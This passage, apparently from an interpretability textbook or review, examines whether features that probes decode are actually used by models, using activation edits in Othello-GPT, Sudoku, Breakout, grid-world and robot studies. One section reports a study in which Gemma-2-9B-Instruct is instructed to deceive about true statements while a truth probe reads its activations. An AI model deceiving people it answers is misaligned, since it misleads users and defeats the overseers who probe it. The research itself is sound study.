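(The study's table numbers layers from 0, so it lists the fifth layer, where the drop is largest, as layer 4.) The largest effects roughly match the layers where the probes are perfect. But edits at the first three layers also changed the model's top prediction in at least 95% of cases, even though, judging by the transfer matrix, the representation seemed absent there. Either those layers already hold a usable early form of the feature, or the edits disturbed something else. Equally large edits in random directions would help decide between these explanations.

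### The causal curve depends on the edit

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model's answers more joyful and compared their edits with random ones. In the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, emotion probes did best at layer 27, the last layer (counting from 0). Adding a "joy" direction there raised an external classifier's joy score by 0.02, the same as adding a random direction. Such edits worked best at layer 20.

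The study describes the gap between reading and steering as about 26-fold, but that figure compares an edit at layer 27 with simultaneous edits at four earlier layers, which raised the score by 0.55. A single edit at layer 18 raised it by 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27, and with only 30 prompts the confidence interval just includes zero. The results support a difference between layers 18 and 27, but not one as large as 26-fold.

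Edits at a single layer can also fade. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a language model along a probe's weights at one layer did not change its behaviour. Probes on the following layers showed that the edit worked at first but disappeared within a few layers. When the same edit covered a range of layers, its effect lasted to the output. A single-layer edit with no effect therefore doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the feature.

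The type of edit matters too. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tested what language models encode about grammar and found that adding a probe's direction to the activations changed nothing at any strength, while replacing whole activations had an effect concentrated at certain layers. The probe's direction may have been wrong, or replacing whole activations may have changed other features as well. In Othello, the effect of an edit also depends on the layer where it starts.

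For BabyAI, researchers could test Yun and colleagues' hypothesis about the top layers by editing the agent's encoded position at each layer of the Missing-State model and recording whether the next action changes to suit the new position. If the effect vanished before the top layers, where the position is easiest to decode, those layers could not be inferring the position to choose that action.

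## Testing whether the model uses a decoded feature

The probe for the agent's cell in GoToLocal is right 99.5% of the time on the Missing-State model, so the agent's position is decodable, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. A model uses a feature if changing the feature's encoding changes the output to match the new value. For example, if the model uses the agent's position, moving the encoded position one cell to the left should make the agent act as if it stood there.

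A probe can score highly on a feature the model doesn't use, for two reasons. First, the probe may infer the feature from something that merely correlates with it. In BabyAI's fixed-layout experiment, for example, probes inferred colours from the agent's position. The model received no information about colour, so it couldn't have used it. Second, the activation may encode the feature while later layers ignore it. For instance, a model might compute every object's colour to find its target, and the distractors' colours might then stay in the residual stream even though no later layer reads them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore recommends using probes to generate hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by intervention, such as editing activations.

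An intervention is most convincing when it changes the output in the specific way the feature predicts and random edits of the same size don't.

### What navigation success shows in BabyAI

Yun and colleagues ran no interventions. For behavioural evidence, they compared how often the Complete-State and Missing-State models completed navigation tasks. When the Missing-State model succeeds, it must have had enough information to act on from the first board, the instruction and its past actions.

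But success doesn't show that the model uses the position the probe decodes. The model could plan a route from the first board and then only count its steps. A probe could still decode the position from the route and the count, but changing a separate encoding of the position wouldn't affect the next action. The two models also receive different inputs, so a difference in their success rates wouldn't show how much either relies on its encoding of the board.

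### Editing one tile in Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues tested use directly by changing a single tile of the board that their two-layer probes read from Othello-GPT.

1. They give the model a partial game and stop after layer 4. The probe reads a board B from the newest move's activation x.
2. They choose a tile and a new state for it, for example E6 from white to black. The resulting board is B′.
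3. They compute the probe's loss L, which is high when the probe gives B′ a low probability, and change the activation so as to lower it:

   x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x.

Here p(x) is the probe's output and α is the step size. This is gradient descent, as in training the probe, but it changes the activation and keeps the probe's weights fixed.
4. They repeat step 3 until the edit is complete, then let the model compute the next layer from the edited activation.
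5. They edit the new activation in the same way and continue up to layer 8. The model then predicts the next move.

The edit has to be repeated because each layer also uses the activations of earlier moves, which still encode the old board. In one example, the researchers flipped a disc at one layer, and the next layer changed it back to its old colour. After further edits, the later layers stopped reversing the change.

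The test set contains 1,000 edits that lead to boards reachable by legal play and 1,000 that lead to unreachable ones. If the edited board has N legal moves, Li and colleagues take the model's top N predictions and count the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them.

| | Mean errors without the edit | Mean errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
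| Unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Every illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one, so each mistake counts twice. A mean of 0.12 on the reachable boards therefore implies that at least 94% of them had no mistakes, and a mean of 0.06 on the unreachable boards implies at least 97%.

The unreachable boards are the stricter test. No legal game leads to them, so the model can't have memorised which moves follow. To predict the right moves, it has to work them out from the edited tile and the rest of the board, much as a player would by applying the rules of Othello.

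Li and colleagues compare the edit only with no edit, and report no random edits of equal size. This omission matters less here than in most experiments, because a random edit could easily disrupt the predictions but would be very unlikely to produce the legal moves of one particular new board 1,000 times.

The result depends on where the edit starts. Layers before the fourth don't yet encode the board reliably, so editing them as well makes the intervention less effective. If the edit starts near the top, the probe decodes the new board, but too few layers remain to compute its legal moves. Li and colleagues also tried penalising changes to the other 63 tiles, with no clear benefit. In a version that started one layer later, errors were between 0.19 and 0.77 with the penalty and 0.22 without it.

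The same edit can show which tiles matter for a prediction. Li and colleagues change one tile at a time and record how far the probability of the predicted move falls. In the model trained on random legal games, the important tiles are almost exactly those that make the move legal. In the model trained on championship games, many other tiles matter too, which is consistent with that model having learned strategy as well as rules.

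These maps also show how an edit can fail to reveal a feature that the model uses. A move in Othello is legal if it traps discs along at least one of eight lines. If it traps discs along two, changing a tile on one line leaves the move legal, so the prediction should stay the same even though the model uses both lines.

### Transplanting a digit in the Sudoku transformer

Nanda and colleagues had edited Othello-GPT along the directions of their linear probes, and Kniazev and Fijalkow applied this approach to Sudoku. They used 300 boards. For each, they took the activation at the end of the clues, x₁, and an activation from the next step, x₂, when a digit d has been added to some cell. Then they copied three components of x₂ into x₁:

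x₁ ← x₁ + Σ (ŵ_S · x₂ − ŵ_S · x₁) ŵ_S.

The sum runs over the cell's row, column and box, and ŵ_S is the direction of the probe for "d is present in S", scaled to length one. The edited activation should encode d as present in all three units, so the model should no longer place d in that cell.

At the fifth layer, where the edit has its largest effect, the model's score for that placement falls by about 25, to −7.9. The top prediction changes in more than 99% of cases. It is less clear whether the edit works by changing what the model encodes about the row, column and box.

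Kniazev and Fijalkow do not report results for random edits of equal size, and they acknowledge that their causal evidence for these directions comes from a single procedure. At the fourth and fifth layers, the new top prediction is a valid placement on the original board in 73% to 76% of cases, which they treat as a sign that the edited state stays coherent. But the figure is 72% at the first layer, where they say the representation is still absent. An edit that merely suppressed the model's original top prediction might also leave another valid placement as the new one.

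A more specific test would measure the scores in other cells. If the model treats d as present in the row, its scores for d should fall in every empty cell of that row, while its scores for other digits there should stay about the same. The study reports only the score of the original placement.

Two other experiments in the study have better controls. In the first, Kniazev and Fijalkow tested three attention heads, each of which attends mainly to one box or to a group of three rows or columns. They replaced each head's output with its average over many puzzles. The scores of illegal placements rose by 0.94 to 1.69 in the head's own region and fell by 0.11 to 0.22 in a comparable region elsewhere.

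The other experiment examined 91 neurons (single units of the feedforward network) in the last layer, each active when one particular cell has only one candidate left. On boards with two such cells, replacing the activity of one cell's neurons with its average lowered the score of the correct digit there by 11.4 and raised the score for the other cell by 0.7. Both experiments are good evidence that the model applies Sudoku's constraints, but they test heads and neurons, not the directions the probes found.

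### Moving the ball and paddle in Breakout

Zhang edited IRIS, the model that predicts Atari frames as tokens, by adding a multiple of a probe's direction at layer 5:

h ← h + α ŵ.

Zhang measured the effect on the next token's probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In Breakout, the correlation between the step size, |α|, and the KL divergence was about 0.97 for the ball's two coordinates and for the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these features.

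This correlation is weak evidence, because almost any direction that affects the output would produce it. KL divergence can't be negative and is zero with no edit, so for small edits it grows roughly with the square of the step size. If the step sizes are spread evenly from zero upwards, the correlation between step size and its square is √(15/16), or 0.97. Zhang reports no test of random directions, which could give the same correlation.

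The size of the change would be more informative if the same α moved both decoded objects equally far. At α = 40, the KL divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and only 0.002 for the ball, from which Zhang infers that the model relies more on the paddle's position. But adding αŵ changes the probe's reading by α times the length of its weight vector, so the same α might move the decoded paddle by many pixels and the decoded ball by very few.

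KL divergence also shows only that the predictions changed, not whether they changed correctly. A better experiment would shift the decoded ball position by five pixels, let IRIS generate the next frame and check whether the ball in that frame is shifted by the same amount.

For Pong, Zhang reports no edits along probe directions. The closest evidence comes from replacing one image token at a time. In Breakout, the resulting change in the predictions correlated moderately with the token's distance from the ball (0.56). In Pong, the correlation was only 0.13, although the ball's position is much easier to decode there.

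| Model | Edit | Does the output change as the feature predicts? | Random edits of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | one tile | yes, to the legal moves of the new board | none reported |
| Sudoku transformer | one digit in a row, column and box | partly, since the digit's placement loses its lead | none reported |
| IRIS, Breakout | position of ball or paddle | not tested | none reported |
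| IRIS, Pong | no edit along probe directions | – | – |

The Othello experiment is the strongest of these because its prediction is so specific.

### Features that move the probe but hardly the answer

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied the gap between what a single probe decodes and what the model uses. The probe uses the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to detect whether a statement is true, while the model answers "True" or "False" under instructions to deceive. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384.

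They ranked these features by how closely each one aligns with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's answer is to each one. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

Tiwari and colleagues then removed three equal-sized groups of features from the activations. Shared features ranked high on both lists, probe-only features ranked high only for the probe, and random features served as a control. The table shows the share of answers that flipped between "True" and "False".

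| Features removed | Average of five runs | Statements not used for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Probe-only | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Removing larger sets of shared features flipped up to 27% of answers. Probe-only features affected the answers less than shared ones did, but they shifted the probe's output about five times as much. Many of the features that most influence the probe therefore have little influence on the model.

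The probe-only features still flipped far more answers than random ones, so they do have some effect. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, which is evidence that the model uses something along it. The experiment shows that one can't tell from a probe's weights alone which parts of the activation the model uses. It doesn't show that the model decodes truth without using it, and it covers only one model and one layer.

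### Steering that works no better than chance

A grid-world experiment shows why random edits are a useful control. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the language model gpt-oss-20b navigate a 9 × 9 grid described in text, where the agent must fetch a key to open a door. Before the model began to reason, linear probes were 100% accurate on held-out states at predicting whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The agent still made poor moves. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and then moved that way.

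Okcu and colleagues tried to change the agent's move by editing the activations of up to 12 tokens at the end of its reasoning. Adding a direction associated with another move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding random directions of the same length, so the apparent successes are not evidence that the chosen direction had a specific effect. Replacing the whole activation at all 12 tokens with activations from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

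Editing the text was far more effective. Adding a sentence that said the agent's second choice was correct made it the preferred move in 62.5% to 100% of cases, depending on how confident the model had been. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

The failed edits are limited evidence that the model doesn't use the world state it encodes. The researchers could decode how decisive the agent was well from the edited tokens, but not where it stood or which move it preferred. A direction for decisiveness wouldn't be expected to select a move. Okcu and colleagues also warn against concluding from them that the information is unused.

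### Robots that encode the instruction and ignore it

World action models are robot controllers that learn to predict future video along with the robot's actions. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested two of them, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, in simulated scenes with six objects. During training, each scene had always come with the same target. The researchers kept the scene and changed only the instruction, so that it named another object within reach.

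FastWAM went for the newly named object in 0.5% of trials and for the old target in 98.3%. For LingBot-VA, the figures were 1.8% and 96.3%. Two robot models that don't predict video made the same mistake. Yet linear probes recovered the newly named object from the models' activations with high accuracy.

The models did respond to language. LingBot-VA's success at the original task fell from 99.6% to 49.2% when an unrelated sentence replaced the instruction. Changing the target also altered the actions that Jiang and colleagues read out from intermediate layers. They conclude that the models encode the new target, but that this information rarely determines which object the robot picks up.

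In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute the view that such an encoded target plays no part in behaviour. Based on two kinds of experiment, they argue that the model uses the instruction, but that a stronger habit from training outweighs it.

In the first, Ji and colleagues trained the models to make the target easier to decode. They trained a linear probe to predict, from the activation of each image patch, which parts of the patch belonged to the object named in the instruction. Unlike ordinary probing, this training also changed the model's weights. The new instructions came with labels for the target's location but no demonstrations of the task. They removed the probes after training. The success rate of OpenWAM, another world action model, rose from 5.1% to 65.1% on tasks where the instruction conflicts with the habit. Its success rate on the original tasks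 fell from 94.0% to 89.2%.

This result shows that decodability and control can rise together, but it doesn't show that the original model used the weak signal. Training changed the weights, so later layers may have started using the signal only during training.

The second kind of experiment avoids this problem by editing activations without any training. Suppose a scene contains objects A and B, and the robot habitually takes B. Let Δ_A be the activation at A's patches minus the activation at B's patches when the instruction names A, and Δ_B the same difference when it names B. Ji and colleagues split these differences into two parts:

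I = (Δ_A − Δ_B)/2

U = (Δ_A + Δ_B)/2.

The vector I reverses when the instruction changes, so it encodes the instruction. The vector U stays the same and contains the habit as well as the difference in appearance between A and B. At one layer of OpenWAM, the average I had a length of 3.4 and the average U a length of 26.1. After training for decodability, the lengths were 14.1 for I and 22.9 for U, and both vectors pointed in nearly the same directions as before. The training therefore seems to have amplified an instruction signal that was already there.

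Adding 32 times I to the patches of the named object raised OpenWAM's success on a set of picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0%. Shifting U between the two objects, so that the habit would favour the named one, raised success to 50.8%. Since neither edit changed the weights, the later layers must already have been able to respond to these directions.

The results of both edits could have other explanations. The experimenter chooses which patches to edit, so adding a large vector to them might attract the robot by making the object stand out. Adding random vectors of the same length to the same patches would test this. Shifting U might work by making A look like B to the model, in which case the robot would still be following its habit. Ji and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging U over scenes, which should cancel some of the differences in appearance.

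The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, partly because their probes decode different information. Jiang and colleagues decode which object the instruction names, while Ji and colleagues decode whether a given image patch belongs to that object. Ji and colleagues' probes averaged 51.5% across layers and components on a model that didn't follow instructions, where chance is 50%, compared with 77.5% after training on demonstrations with conflicting instructions. A model may therefore encode the target's name clearly without linking it firmly to a place in the scene.

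Whether the original model "uses" the instruction depends on the strength of the edit. The signal almost never determines which object the robot takes at its normal strength, but it often does when amplified 32 times, so the model has a route from the signal to the action. Finding the smallest amplification that changes the robot's choice would show how close the signal is to outweighing the other influences on that choice.

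### Removing a feature

Researchers can also delete a feature and see whether the model gets worse at its task. Elazar and colleagues introduced this test in 2021 as amnesic probing. For a yes-or-no feature, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, the test removes the activation's component along the probe's direction, as in the Chameleon-7B experiment, so the probe can no longer distinguish yes from no. One deletion is rarely enough, because a new probe may find the same feature along another direction. Iterative nullspace projection therefore trains a new probe on what remains, deletes its direction too, and repeats until linear probes fail. The model then continues from the reduced activation. According to Tiwari and colleagues, Elazar and colleagues found that how well a probe decodes a property need not correlate with how much the property matters for the task.

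Deleting a feature tests whether the model needs it, while transplanting the feature from another run tests whether it is enough to change the output. If a model has two copies of the agent's position, transplanting one copy might change the output even though deleting that copy doesn't reduce performance.

Unchanged performance after a feature is deleted doesn't prove that the model ignored it, because the deletion may have been incomplete. Linear projection removes only what linear probes can find, so using it to delete the disc colours, black and white, from Othello-GPT would leave them recoverable by a two-layer probe.

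A drop in performance is ambiguous too, because a deletion can damage other features. The agent's cell in GoToLocal has 36 possible values, so a linear probe for it can use up to 35 independent directions. Ten rounds of deletion could remove 350 of the activation's 768 dimensions, and the model might well fail for reasons unrelated to position. Deleting the same number of random directions would show how much of the drop comes from the number of dimensions removed.

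### What interventions leave open

Edited activations may be unlike any the model produces by itself, so we may learn little about normal runs from its response to them. Ji and colleagues raise this possibility for their own edits. At the layer where they measured I, adding 32 times its average would mean adding a vector of length 109, almost eight times the length of I after training.

Researchers can check whether an edit produces realistic activations by comparing them with natural ones. If the edited Othello board is reachable, they could find a real game that leads to it and measure the distance between the edited activation and the one from that game. The two wouldn't match exactly, because activations also reflect move order, but the distance should be similar to that between activations from two real games that end in the same position.

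An edit can also change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, a and b. When a feature is present, a is 1, and when it is absent, a is −1, but no later layer uses a. In normal runs b is always 0, but changing it would affect later layers. A probe with equal weights on a and b decodes the feature perfectly in normal runs, because b adds nothing to its score.

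Transplanting the component along the probe's direction from a run with the feature, (1, 0), into a run without it, (−1, 0), gives (0, 1) by the formula used for Sudoku. The output changes because b has changed, although b never carried the feature and the model never used a. Comparing the edit with edits along random directions might not expose the error, since few random directions would move b as much. Editing a and b separately would expose it, but in a real network researchers don't know in advance how to split a direction into such parts.

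Finally, an edit may fail because the probe's direction is wrong. Many directions can separate the same training examples, and the one a probe finds depends on how researchers train it. Tiwari and colleagues fitted a logistic-regression probe for truth with different strengths of regularisation. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but its 30 most important features changed almost completely. The overlap between the top 30 features of the most strongly regularised probe and those of the unregularised probe was only 0.07, where 1 means identical sets.

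An edit that has no effect is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a feature, unless researchers have tried several directions and probed the later layers, as Li and colleagues did, to confirm that the edit lasts.
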